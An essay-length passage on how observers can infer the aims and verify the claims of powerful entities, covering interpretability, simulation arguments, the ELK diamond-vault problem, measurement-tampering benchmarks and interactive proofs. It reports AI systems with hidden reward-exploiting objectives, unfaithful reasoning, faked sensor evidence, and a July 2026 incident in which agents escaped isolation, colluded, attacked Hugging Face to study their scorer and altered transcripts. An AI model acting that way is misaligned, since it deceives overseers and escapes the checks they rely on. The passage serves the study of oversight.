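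Justin McBrayer and Philip Swenson, as quoted in *Wielenberg's Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson's response* (2013), defend a weaker claim, that "other things being equal" God would tell us only the truth. But a sceptical theist says she can't judge whether other things are equal. Hendricks replies with a more everyday example. The philosopher William Alston once revealed at the end of an essay that he had deliberately given it a misleading title. Any author might have a reason to do this, and readers can't tell in advance which authors have one, but they can still reasonably expect a book called *The Fall and Hypertime* to be about the Fall and hypertime.

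This is true of books because readers have met thousands of titles and nearly all were accurate. A similar record would help with an entity that had made many statements people could check, although an entity with one important lie to tell might be truthful about everything else. Segal's appeal to moral perfection may be enough for a god who is good by definition, but it can't be used for an alien or a superintelligence, whose goodness is in question. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence would be too deep for us to judge its actions has the same reason not to be reassured by what it says.

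### Pipes, cables and gears

What an entity builds is sometimes more informative than what it says. In *Instrumental Convergence* (Yudkowsky, 2025), the reader lands on a distant planet and finds a structure of giant metal pipes, crossed by cables carrying high-voltage currents. The cables are superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. The reader doesn't know who built the structure or why, but can guess that the builders used hard metal because the pipes had to keep their shape, and superconductors because they wanted to move energy without wasting it.

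An observer can infer some of the aims of a being she does not understand, because many final aims share the same intermediate aims. Builders who want to compose music, cure diseases or conquer their neighbours all need energy, and physics makes some ways of moving it more efficient than others, whoever the builder is. A structure that moved energy with almost no waste would be very unlikely to arise by accident, so it would be good evidence that something was trying to move energy.

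For the same reason, finding the cables is weak evidence about what the energy is for. If musicians and conquerors are equally likely to lay such cables, finding them does not change the odds between the two. To learn more, the visitor would have to follow the cables to something that only one of the two groups would build.

The Antikythera mechanism, a corroded bronze device that divers recovered from a Greek shipwreck in 1901, shows how much people can infer about makers' aims from an object they left behind. Researchers found that one of its gears has 223 teeth. Eclipses repeat in a cycle of 223 lunar months, and the gear is part of a mechanism that predicted them. No ancient text explains the device in full, but hardly anyone doubts that its makers wanted to track the Moon. Whether they wanted it for teaching, astrology or showing off is less clear. The researchers also had advantages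 that the scientists studying the alien ocean in Lem's *Solaris* lack, since the makers were human, lived under the same Moon and covered the device in Greek inscriptions. Those scientists never find a known pattern, like the eclipse cycle, that explains the ocean's structures.

An observer may not need to know a being's final aim if its intermediate aim is harmful enough. If the being is collecting the energy that people live on, those people will go short whether it uses the energy for concert halls or weapons.

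### Signals of unknown cost

A friendly entity might try to prove its intentions by doing something expensive. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how this can work among people. If a qualification takes able workers less effort than it takes others, employers can treat it as a sign of ability even if the course teaches nothing. With an entity, suppose that being trusted is worth B to it, and that a gesture costs a friendly entity F and a hostile one H. The gesture separates them when

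F < B < H.

Suppose an entity gains 10 units of benefit from being trusted, and would lose 4 units by making a gesture to earn that trust if it is friendly, or 12 if it is hostile. Only a friendly entity will make the gesture. If either kind would lose only 4, both will make it and the observer learns nothing.

She would therefore have to know how much the entity gives up when it makes a gift. A ton of gold is a generous gift from a person, but a being that can move planets may not notice the loss. She would also need to know how much the entity values her trust, which may be a great deal if it plans to take everything she owns.

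The most promising gestures are those that would set a hostile entity back far more than a harmless one. An entity that gives up its only weapon loses little if it meant no harm, but loses its means of attack if it was planning one. The observer has to know that it has no other weapon, however, and that requires an upper bound on its capability, which tests of its behaviour rarely give. With an AI system, this is easier to establish when people know what hardware it runs on and can check that a permission they have withdrawn is gone.

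### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behaviour. The developers of an AI model can also examine its internal states, which can help them distinguish between explanations that fit its behaviour equally well. If the machine in the village contained only a list of places to turn, habit would fully explain its turning. If it first calculated how many people lived there, and went straight on whenever somebody set that internal number to zero, it would be hard to deny that it was taking the people into account.

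Researchers have found a small intermediate aim in a language model before the model acted on it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it". The model's next line ended in "rabbit", and the researchers could detect a pattern of activity that stood for "rabbit" before the model wrote the first word of that line. When they suppressed the pattern, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit", which confirmed that the pattern represented the planned rhyme.

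Finding an aim that somebody has hidden is harder. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn high scores from the programs that rate models during training, even if that meant exploiting the programs' mistakes. It believed, for instance, that these programs gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three that could examine both its internals and its training data succeeded, and the one that could examine neither failed. The result therefore doesn't show that the internals alone would have been enough.

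A model's written reasoning can be misleading about its aims, even though it looks like a direct view of them. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the same model to add 36 and 59, one part of it estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to the answers to their questions. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Developers have since replaced all these models, and the percentages may be quite different for newer ones.

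Researchers can examine a model's internals directly instead of relying on its own account, but the methods work only some of the time. Lindsey and colleagues said that theirs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers also have to label the patterns they find, usually by seeing which inputs activate them, which is easy when a pattern represents something familiar, such as rabbits. A pattern that represented something no human had thought of might look like noise or be labelled as the nearest familiar thing. Researchers could therefore misread an entity whose aims depended on such concepts, even if they could inspect every number inside it.

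## Observation when the entity controls the surroundings

An observer who reads the numbers inside an AI model trusts her screen to show them accurately. A powerful enough entity could tamper with her instruments or surroundings so that she sees something other than what is there. Tampering can mislead her about anything within the entity's reach, whereas failing a test on purpose hides only a fact about the entity itself.

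### From one sensor to the observer's own mind

How much she can still learn depends on how far the entity's control extends.

| What the entity controls | Example | What the observer can still use |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | A photograph taped over a camera | The other sensors |
| Which events she hears about | A censor who lets only good news through | Each true report, as evidence about that one event |
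| All her instruments and records | Every thermometer in a building reads 20°C | Her own senses and memory |
| Everything around her | A simulated world | Logic, arithmetic and the fact that something is producing what she sees |
| Her own reasoning | A demon that corrupts her thoughts | Almost nothing |

If the entity controls only one sensor, a second sensor will often expose it. If a camera shows a closed door but the door's alarm indicates that it is open, the observer knows that one of them is wrong, but not which one.

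An entity that controls the news can mislead observers without falsifying anything. Suppose a machine has burned 50 of 100 villages and lets letters through only from the rest. An observer receives 20 letters, each from a different village that the machine spared. If letters reached her at random, the chance of getting none from a burned village would be less than one in a million, but here it is certain because the machine chooses the letters. She can tell that the machine spared at least 20 villages, but not how many it burned.

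Some astronomers have proposed that aliens select what we see in much the same way. John Ball's zoo hypothesis of 1973, as *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) summarises it, is that advanced civilisations share a policy of avoiding contact with newcomers. Webb, in *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens... Where Is Everybody?*, complains that the only prediction this makes is that we will find nobody. He could equally explain the lack of fairies in his garden by claiming that they turn invisible whenever anyone looks. He also points out that a single civilisation could break the policy. If each of 100 civilisations had a 99% chance of keeping to it, the chance that they all would is

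0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%,

and for 1,000 civilisations it is about 0.004%. An entity acting alone would not have this difficulty.

When the entity controls every instrument, the observer can still use her own senses. If all the thermometers read 20°C and she can see her own breath, she should doubt the thermometers. Her senses can't check anything too small, distant or fast for her to perceive, which includes most of what scientists study.

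An entity that controls everything around an observer also controls what she perceives, but she can still put a lower bound on its power. If a second moon appears in the sky, the entity can either make moons or make everyone see one, and either ability is impressive. She can't infer which of the two it did, or why.

### Descartes's demon

In his *Meditations* (1641), the French philosopher René Descartes imagined that a powerful and cunning demon was using all its energy to deceive him. The sky, the earth and his own hands might be illusions. He even wondered whether something could make him go wrong every time he added two and three. He could still be certain that he existed, because a demon can't deceive someone who does not exist. Descartes tried to recover his other beliefs by proving that there is a perfect God, who would not allow such thorough deception. Critics have long objected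 that a demon able to corrupt his arithmetic could have corrupted this proof too.

One standard reply to the demon is that the ordinary world explains our experience better than a deceiver does. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a version of this reply in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) when he discussed the idea that life is one long dream. He granted that this was logically possible, but he saw no reason to believe it and thought that real objects gave a simpler explanation. If he saw a cat in one corner of a room and later in another, it was natural to suppose that it had walked across. A deceiver would have to plan both appearances and make them fit.

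A perfect deception would produce the same observations as the real world, so this reply can only affect the odds an observer starts with. It suits someone with no independent evidence of a deceiver, but it is weaker for someone who already knows that a powerful entity is nearby, because she doesn't have to assume that a possible deceiver exists.

An observer who suspects that the entity has corrupted her reasoning still has no good reason to doubt everything. She must use that same reasoning to judge any evidence of corruption, so if all of it were unsound, she could not trust her conclusion that it was. She may reasonably suspect some of her thoughts, as people do when drunk or very tired, and use the others to check them.

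### Baxter's planetarium

In *The Planetarium Hypothesis* (2001), the British science-fiction writer Stephen Baxter suggested that we see no aliens because we live in a kind of virtual-reality planetarium that makes the universe look empty. Unlike a demon, an alien civilisation would need energy to do this. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox VII* suggests that the builders may want to protect us, themselves or other species from the dangers of contact.

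Baxter used quantum physics and thermodynamics to estimate the energy that simulations of different sizes and quality would need. The physics behind such estimates comes down to two limits. A region of radius R that contains a mass M can hold at most 2πcMR / (ħ ln 2) bits of information, where c is the speed of light and ħ is the constant in Lloyd's limit on computing speed. Erasing one bit at temperature T costs at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Multiplying these gives

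E = 2πkTcMR / ħ

as the energy for a perfect simulation, one that keeps track of everything the region could possibly contain. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of deep space, this comes to about 7 × 10²⁰ joules for each kilogram of contents and each metre of radius. That is slightly more energy than humanity uses in a year.

The energy needed rises steeply with size, because a larger region usually contains more mass as well. At constant density, a region ten times as wide needs 10,000 times the energy.

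| What the simulation reproduces perfectly | Energy needed | Time for a Type III civilisation to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's surface to a depth of one kilometre | 3 × 10⁴⁸ joules | Under 3,000 years |
| The whole Earth | 2.5 × 10⁵² joules | About 20 million years |
| A region 100 light years across, with the mass of 700 Suns | 4 × 10⁷¹ joules | More than 10²⁶ years |

The last column assumes Universe Today's figure of 4 × 10³⁷ watts for a civilisation that controls a whole galaxy. Baxter concluded that such a civilisation could perfectly simulate a world containing our present civilisation. By this formula, that seems possible if the builders can save up energy or leave out most of the planet's interior. He also concluded that no conceivable machine could contain a human culture spread over about 100 light years. This is consistent with the formula, since the energy required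 exceeds all the energy in the observable universe, including the energy locked up in matter.

An imperfect planetarium would be far cheaper. To fake the night sky, the builders need only fake its light, and starlight carries roughly six millionths of a watt across each square metre of space. A shell of radius R around the Solar System would have to shine inwards with a power of

P = 4πR² × (6 × 10⁻⁶ watts per square metre).

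For a shell at 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, P is about 2 × 10²² watts, or one twenty-thousandth of the Sun's output. But Webb, writing some years ago, put one of the Voyager spacecraft at 127 times the Earth's distance. It would already have hit such a shell, so the builders would also have to fake its signals.

Observers can therefore make deception harder by exploring more widely and measuring more closely. If Baxter is right, a human culture that spread far enough would eventually make the illusion impossible for its builders to maintain. The builders might prevent this by keeping people at home, and Universe Today suggests that they could have imposed the speed of light as a limit to do so. An observer inside the planetarium would have no way to tell whether the limit was imposed or was an ordinary law of nature.

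### Vazza's energy argument

Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that if advanced civilisations run many simulations containing conscious beings, those beings will vastly outnumber the unsimulated ones, so a conscious being is probably simulated. The astronomer David Kipping, quoted in Universe Today, allowed for the possibility that nobody runs such simulations and put the probability that we are in one at slightly under 50%.

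The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculated whether anyone could have the resources to run such a simulation. He applied the same two limits to three versions. The first two include detail down to the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, the smallest length that seems to be meaningful in present physics.

| What the computer simulates | Information | Least energy to store it | Comparison |
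|---|---|---|---|
| The observable universe in the finest detail | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ joules | About 3 × 10³⁰ times the energy the universe contains |
| The Earth in the finest detail | 10⁷⁵ bits | 2.5 × 10⁵² joules | The mass of a large cluster of stars, turned into energy |
| The Earth in coarser detail | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ bits | 4 × 10²⁸ joules | Two minutes of the Sun's output |

Vazza based the coarser level of detail on what physicists on Earth could notice. Detectors have picked up neutrinos, particles that pass through the whole planet almost undisturbed, with energies of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. A particle with that energy has a wavelength of about 10⁻²³ metres, so he argued that a simulation with detail any coarser than that would not match the observations.

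Storing the coarser Earth looks feasible, but simulating it would be extremely slow. Light crosses 10⁻²³ metres in about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so the computer would have to update every bit more than 10³¹ times for each simulated second. Even a small black hole, which Vazza treats as the fastest computer that physics allows, would take between about 1.3 million and 95 million years to simulate one second. Running in real time would require more power than he thinks anyone could collect. He concluded that no universe with our physics could be simulating ours.

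The slowness is a weaker objection than the lack of energy, because the people in a simulation can't notice how slowly it runs. Their clocks and thoughts slow down with it. The simulator would have to wait over 200,000 times the present age of the universe for an eighty-year life to finish. Vazza calls such a project implausible for any purpose, but that is a judgement about the simulator's aims, which would be especially hard for an observer to know.

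Vazza's figures for storage may also be too high. He uses the most information a region could hold, but the Earth probably holds much less. Describing the planet's roughly 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ atoms at a thousand bits each would take about 10²² times less information than his figure for the finest detail. That description might leave out a great deal, since the quantum states of many atoms together can be far more complicated than a list of separate atoms. Vazza accepts that a simulation might need fewer bits, but he thinks a saving of several orders of magnitude is implausible.

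### Faking only what people check

The main dispute is whether the simulator has to compute the planet at all. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an essay replying to Vazza, points out that Bostrom had already called it infeasible to simulate the whole universe down to the quantum level. He proposed simulating only enough that the inhabitants "don't notice any irregularities". The simulator could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in highly compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail when someone looks through a microscope.

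On this view, the simulator only has to make a neutrino detector give a believable reading, not compute the neutrino's path through the Earth. Vazza partly concedes this in a footnote, saying the simulator could use a modest amount of computing to make fake data that keeps astronomers busy. If it can invent readings for a telescope, it could probably invent them for a neutrino detector too.

According to the essay, Vazza answers that simulating many people who share a consistent world and do experiments in it would quickly become as demanding as simulating the planet itself. The essay criticizes him for asserting this without an argument. But his worry has some merit, because invented readings have to agree with one another. Astronomers compare results from different telescopes and go back to old photographs when they discover something new. A simulator that made up each reading as it went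 along would have to remember what it had shown to whom.

Some devices, such as computers, depend on unobserved microscopic events but give results that people can check, and Bostrom allowed that these results would be difficult to invent. If someone multiplies two large prime numbers and a friend's computer recovers them from the product alone, then something did the computation needed to find them. *Simulation Inferences* concludes more generally that the inhabitants of a simulation could put a lower bound on the computing power of the world that runs it. They would get no upper bound this way.

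### A simulator with different laws

Vazza's calculation assumes that the simulator lives under our physics, and he tested how much this matters. He used a computer to generate a million imaginary universes with the same form of physical laws as ours, but varied six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, over 40 orders of magnitude. In some of these universes, a coarse simulation of our Earth could run in real time on about the power of one nuclear reactor, after he adjusted for that universe's scales of time and mass. The constants in those universes differ from ours by orders of magnitude, and he did not try to determine whether anyone could live there.

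A simulator's world might also have entirely different laws. Vazza compares us with conscious characters inside the video game *Pac-Man*. They might correctly guess that they live in a simulation and even measure how coarse it is, but they would know nothing of gravity or a third dimension, and they would probably measure energy in Power Pellets. He admits that calculation can't tell us anything about such a simulator. *We are probably not Sims* similarly concludes that a universe simulating ours in fine detail would have to differ greatly from it in size and information content.

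The energy argument therefore rules out a simulator that computes the whole Earth in fine detail as we watch, but only if the simulator shares our physics. It applies to Baxter's aliens, who presumably live in our universe, but not to a simulator outside it.

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) tries to prove that our universe could not be simulated by anything that works as a computer does. It argues that a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can establish, so no algorithm could reproduce our universe. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that this confuses proving facts about a system with running it. To rule out a simulation, physicists would have to show that nature solves an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next, and nobody has found a process that does. The reply seems right, because a computer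 can run each step of a program that tests Goldbach's conjecture even if nobody can prove whether the program will ever stop.

Evidence for a simulation is easier to imagine than evidence against one. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) lists possible signs, such as rounding errors in the laws of physics or limits caused by a finite grid. *Constraints on the universe as a numerical simulation* (2014) examined what would follow if space were a grid of tiny cubes. The most energetic cosmic rays, which are particles from space, might travel in some directions more than others. Their observed energies already imply that the cubes, if they exist, are at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres wide. Finding such a directional pattern would be striking, but a natural grid might also produce it. If physicists found no pattern, the cubes might be smaller still, the simulator might not use cubes, or it might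 have corrected the readings.

*The Future of Scientific Simulations* (2008) uses a principle of the philosopher Leibniz to dismiss the question of whether we live in a simulation. The argument is that if we have no way to distinguish reality from a simulation, the two are identical, and the simulation hypothesis is useless unless somebody finds a bug. This would be reasonable if the two could never differ in what we observe, but a simulator can switch its program off or start to interfere with it. The two hypotheses may therefore fit everything people have seen so far and still lead to different predictions about the future.

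### The diamond in the vault

An entity that controls only part of its surroundings is a more practical problem, and AI researchers have a standard example of it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault's machinery is too complicated for its owners to operate or understand, so they judge the AI by watching the diamond on camera.

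An AI guarding a diamond could keep thieves out, or it could let a thief take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The footage looks the same either way, so owners who reward good footage will reward both plans equally. If stopping thieves is difficult and putting up the screen is easy, the owners may end up with an AI that puts up the screen.

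The obvious remedy is to add more cameras. Suppose the diamond is gone, and each sensor has a 5% chance of showing it anyway because of some ordinary fault. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the AI has tampered with all of the sensors at once. If ordinary faults are independent, the chance that all n sensors show a diamond is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05ⁿ.

| Number of sensors | Chance that all of them show a missing diamond |
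|---|---|
| 1 | 5.95% |
| 2 | 1.25% |
| 3 | 1.01% |
| 10 | 1.00% |

Adding a second sensor helps a great deal, but by the tenth the benefit is very small. Because of the 1% chance of tampering, unanimous readings can't multiply the odds that the diamond is there by more than 100, however many sensors the owners install. Once the readings are close to that limit, more sensors are worth having only if they make tampering harder, for example by working on different principles or by being somewhere the AI can't reach.

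Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a way to use the AI's internal information about the vault. An AI that can predict the footage from every plan has to keep track of the screen, so it probably contains information about where the diamond has gone. The owners could train it to answer questions about the vault, using cases where they already know the answers.

But the AI could get a perfect score in that training in two ways. It might report what it has worked out about the diamond, or what a person would conclude from watching the footage. These answers differ only when the footage is misleading, and the owners can't include those cases in the training if the footage has misled them too. In the cases they can grade, they can't tell from the AI's answers which of the two it is reporting.

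### Detecting tampered measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues wrote thousands of short computer programs that let researchers experiment on the vault. In each program, a list called the vault starts out containing a diamond, and a robber and a protector take several actions. The program then measures how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest object is, and whether the printed contents include a diamond.

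In one of these programs, the protector puts a rock as hard as the diamond in the vault, then changes the code so that the vault always reports a diamond's shine and prints a diamond in its contents. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three measurements still suggest that it is safe.

The task is to train a language model to recognise such cases without telling it which they are. The researchers gave it some easy programs with no tampering and many harder ones where tampering was possible. A model can get every easy program right by learning to predict whether all the measurements look good instead of whether the diamond is there. To see which it had learned, the researchers took pairs of cases, one with a real diamond and one with a faked one, and counted how often the model gave the real one a higher score, which would happen half the time by guessing.

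The researchers built three other datasets. One contains stories in which an AI system must make a profit by a deadline, and an auditor verifies the result by checking the bank's website, phoning the bank and reviewing the transactions. In some stories, the AI fakes the evidence instead of making the money. Across the four datasets, the researchers' detection methods usually beat simple alternatives but fell short of the best possible performance.

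The benchmarks may be easier than the real problem, because researchers designed the tampering and it includes only tricks that people thought of. The methods also require some cases known to be free of tampering. The developers of an AI system may have such cases from early in its training, when they can still follow what it does. Nobody would have them for an alien civilisation that had been nearby since before people kept records.

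### The July 2026 incident

AI agents have since tried to tamper with their own tests without anyone designing the tampering. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on many agents at once, each supposed to be isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would mark their work, so stealing the answers does not seem to have been the main aim.

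The agents who started this had usually received tasks that had been made impossible by mistake, so they could pass only by deceiving the scorer. They wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they looked for ways to alter the records of their actions. METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. That figure is best read as a minimum, since it excludes undetected alterations.

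OpenAI had also been mistaken about how much the agents controlled. The test was designed on the assumption that each agent could affect only its own small environment, but together they reached other agents, an outside company and some of the records that people would later use to work out what happened. An observer may think an entity controls one sensor when it controls several.

METR's finding about motive is fairly credible, even though the agents altered records so that they seemed to have run a different command from the one they ran. The evidence about motive included more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which showed what hundreds of agents wrote to one another and reasoned privately. Faking all of this consistently would have been difficult, and there is no sign that the agents tried.

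### What independent channels can add

METR was itself a partly independent channel. OpenAI did not pay it for the investigation, but METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied the data and could remove confidential material from the published report. The datasets missed a small part of the agents' activity. They were also far too large for three people to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

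The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to be able to investigate such incidents more fully. These investigators would ask whether agents tried to deceive people, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether particular training reinforced the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

A second channel is useful to the extent that the entity can't reach it, doesn't know about it or can't change it in time. Records from before the entity arrived meet the last condition if they exist in enough places. For example, to hide that it had moved a star, the entity would have to find and alter every old star chart in every library and private house.

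Surprise can also make a channel independent. Suppose an entity has emptied 10 of the 100 crates in a warehouse, but its inventory lists all 100 as full. If an observer opens 20 crates at random, she has about a 90% chance of finding at least one empty. If she announces her choice a day ahead, the entity can refill those crates from others, and her chance may fall to zero. She therefore needs a way of choosing that the entity can't predict or influence, which is hard if the entity also controls the computer that picks her random numbers.

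When two instruments disagree, the observer learns that something is wrong, but she can't rely on the majority to tell her which reading is correct. An entity that controls three of her five instruments can determine what the majority shows. If she has good reason to think one instrument is out of the entity's reach, that instrument's reading should count for more than the other four.

When all the vault owner's channels agree, how much she learns depends on whether they share a weak point. Five laboratories in five countries may all use the same software, and five witnesses may all have read the same forged newspaper. She can look for such weaknesses and remove those she finds. But she can't remove one that depends on a means of tampering she has never thought of, and a strongly uncontainable entity may well have such a means. If the entity controls everything around her, it also controls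 the materials for each new instrument she builds.

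## Checking an entity's claims without understanding it

An observer can check some very strong claims about an entity's power, including claims about problems she could never solve herself, even if the entity controls everything around her except a pencil, some paper and a coin whose fall it can't see.

She can do this because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the two numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 may take two dozen divisions, but confirming that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. If each factor were a prime with five hundred digits, finding them could take today's computers longer than the age of the universe, but checking them would still take a fraction of a second. An entity that found them would have done something no human can do, and the observer would not need to know how. She should pick the primes herself and keep them secret, though,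 because anybody can multiply two primes and then pretend to have discovered them.

Some claims seem to have no short proof that a person could check. A salesman who claims to know a route of under 10,000 kilometres through a thousand towns can prove it by showing the route. If he claims that no such route exists, he seems to have nothing to show except the length of every possible route.

*The Fable of the Chessmaster*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, retells a story in which a man on a street corner says he is God. He beats Kasparov at chess to prove it, then claims that nobody can ever beat him when he plays White. An onlooker objects that there are more sequences of moves than atoms in the universe, so the crowd will be dead before it has tried them all. But the crowd can test the claim with a short series of random questions, each based on the previous answer, until it is as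 sure as it likes that the man is telling the truth, or catches him lying.

Computer scientists call this kind of questioning an interactive proof. A prover, which may be dishonest and have unlimited computing power, makes a claim to a much weaker verifier. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover can have more than a tiny chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

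### Two networks and a coin

The standard example uses networks of dots joined by lines. Two networks count as the same if renaming the dots in one can turn it into the other. Six people holding hands in one ring form a different network from six people in two rings of three, although everyone holds two hands in both. This is easy to see with six people, but a network of 10,000 dots has about 10³⁵⁶⁵⁹ possible renamings, too many for anyone to try.

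A prover says that two such networks, G and H, are different. The verifier can test this as follows:

1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H.
2. She renames the dots of the chosen network at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says whether it came from G or H.
4. She compares the answer with her coin, then starts again with a new toss and new names.

If the networks G and H really are different, a powerful enough prover will always identify which one the verifier started with. If they are the same, the renamed copy could equally well have come from either, and no amount of thought will reveal which. A bluffing prover then has a 1/2 chance of being right each time and a less than one in a million chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row, the same as a predictor that guesses 20 bits. After 20 correct answers, a verifier who began by thinking it a thousand times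 more likely that the networks were the same would now think it about a thousand times more likely that they were different.

This holds however clever a bluffing prover is, as long as it cannot see the coin.

The verifier learns nothing about why the networks differ, because the prover only tells her which one she picked, and she already knew that. She also can't use a record of the 20 correct answers to convince anyone else, since anyone could forge one by tossing the coins and filling in both sides. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) explains that something similar can be done for any theorem that has an ordinary proof. Someone who had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, could convince experts over the internet that it is true while revealing nothing about her proof except a limit on its length. That method also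 requires a code that the experts can't break.

### What Shamir's theorem adds

Ordinary computers are already good at comparing networks, so passing this test would not show that an entity is a god. The Israeli computer scientist Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs also work for every problem in PSPACE, the much larger class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. "Moderate" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The verifier's own work stays moderate in the same sense, even when solving the problem takes an immense amount of time. A machine with only 300 bits of memory can run for up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, steps before it has to stop or repeat itself.

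PSPACE includes working out which player can force a win at Hex or Connect Four on a board of any size, and at chess if the rules limit the number of moves. It also includes checking the salesman's claim that no shorter route exists. According to *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021), it was a major open question whether claims like his had interactive proofs until Noam Nisan found a way to prove them with several provers.

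The main trick is to turn the claim into arithmetic. Take the formula

g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + 4xy.

If x and y can each be 0 or 1, its four values are 0, 2, 3 and 9, which add up to 14. The verifier could do this sum herself, but with 100 variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ values, or about 10³⁰. So she asks the prover to add up only over y and send the total as a function of x. An honest prover sends 8x + 3. This equals 3 when x is 0 and 11 when x is 1, and these also add up to 14.

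A dishonest prover that claimed a total of 23 would have to send a different line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 23, such as 7x + 8, which gives 8 and 15. The verifier then picks a random value for x, say 9, and makes the prover defend its line's value there, which is 71. The true value is 75, so the prover has to defend another false claim, this time about a formula with one fewer variable. The verifier fixes the remaining variables in the same way, then calculates a single value of the formula herself and compares it with the prover's last claim.

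Two different straight lines cross at most once, and these two cross at x = 5. If she picks from a million numbers, a lie has at most a one in a million chance of going undetected in each round, and at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance over a hundred rounds. She can make that chance as small as she likes by picking from more numbers. The formulas for games are harder because they mix sums with products, but the principle is the same.

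Aaronson calls the study of how hard problems are "quantitative theology", and takes Shamir's theorem as its answer to how a god could reveal itself to mortals. He stresses that the proof depends on mortals being able to ask questions. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that if the man with the beard could only lecture, he would need longer than the age of the universe to prove his claim.

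It is less clear what the man would have proved about himself. One reader of the fable pointed out that White might have a trick that works only from the opening position, and suggested also questioning the man about random positions. Another proposed asking him to break a type of code. Aaronson replied that the crowd should use a code the man could not have known in advance, since otherwise he might just be a prophet who had once spoken to God. Even then, he might be relaying answers from God. The crowd can infer from the answers that their source has at least enough power to produce them, but not whether that source is the man himself.

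Shamir's theorem also limits what a single prover can demonstrate, regardless of anyone's preferences. Given enough time, a machine with moderate memory could run through every conversation the verifier might have and find the answers most likely to satisfy her. A being that could solve the halting problem therefore couldn't prove this to her, because a lesser being could give equally convincing answers.

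A verifier can check harder claims if there are two provers and she questions them in separate rooms, as detectives do with suspects. Yuen's *A visit from Alice and Bob* tells a story in which two visitors use this arrangement to prove that they can solve far harder problems than one visitor could. They can prove still more if they share entangled particles, which give more closely matched results than any plan agreed beforehand could. In 2020 five computer scientists showed that two provers who share entangled particles can convince a verifier that a program will eventually stop, if it will, however long it takes. But the verifier has to be sure that the provers can't talk to each other, and OpenAI believed something similar about the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

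### What the verifier takes for granted

The network test works only if the prover can't see the coin. Aaronson points out that a wizard who could look into the verifier's study would answer every question correctly even if the networks were the same, so his answers should convince her only to the extent that she believes he can't look. If there is any chance that he can, further correct answers can raise her confidence that the networks differ only so far, just as the chance of tampering limited the value of extra cameras in the diamond's vault.

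With the formulas, the verifier announces each random number after the prover has committed to a line, but the prover must not be able to predict the number beforehand. If it had known that she would choose 5, the line 7x + 8 would have passed her check, since both lines give 43 at x = 5.

An entity that controls her surroundings could see the coin, load it or alter what she has written down. To trust the test, she would have to assume limits on the entity's power, and those limits are what she wanted to find out.

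She also has to state the claim exactly. "These two networks are different" and "White can force a win" have definite meanings, but nobody knows how to turn "this plan is wise" into a formula.

### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematicians have recently faced a milder version of this problem, because AI systems are producing proofs that few people can follow. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to check without expert review. One solution is to write the proof in Lean, a language so exact that a computer can check every step. A reader who trusts the checker then needs to understand only the statement of the theorem. She doesn't need a hidden coin either, because she has the full proof.

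Writing everything out can take an enormous amount of text. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. In theory, even a proof that long can be quick to check. Aaronson describes a theorem that lets anyone rewrite a formal proof so that a reader becomes confident in it after looking at only 10 or 20 of its bits at random.

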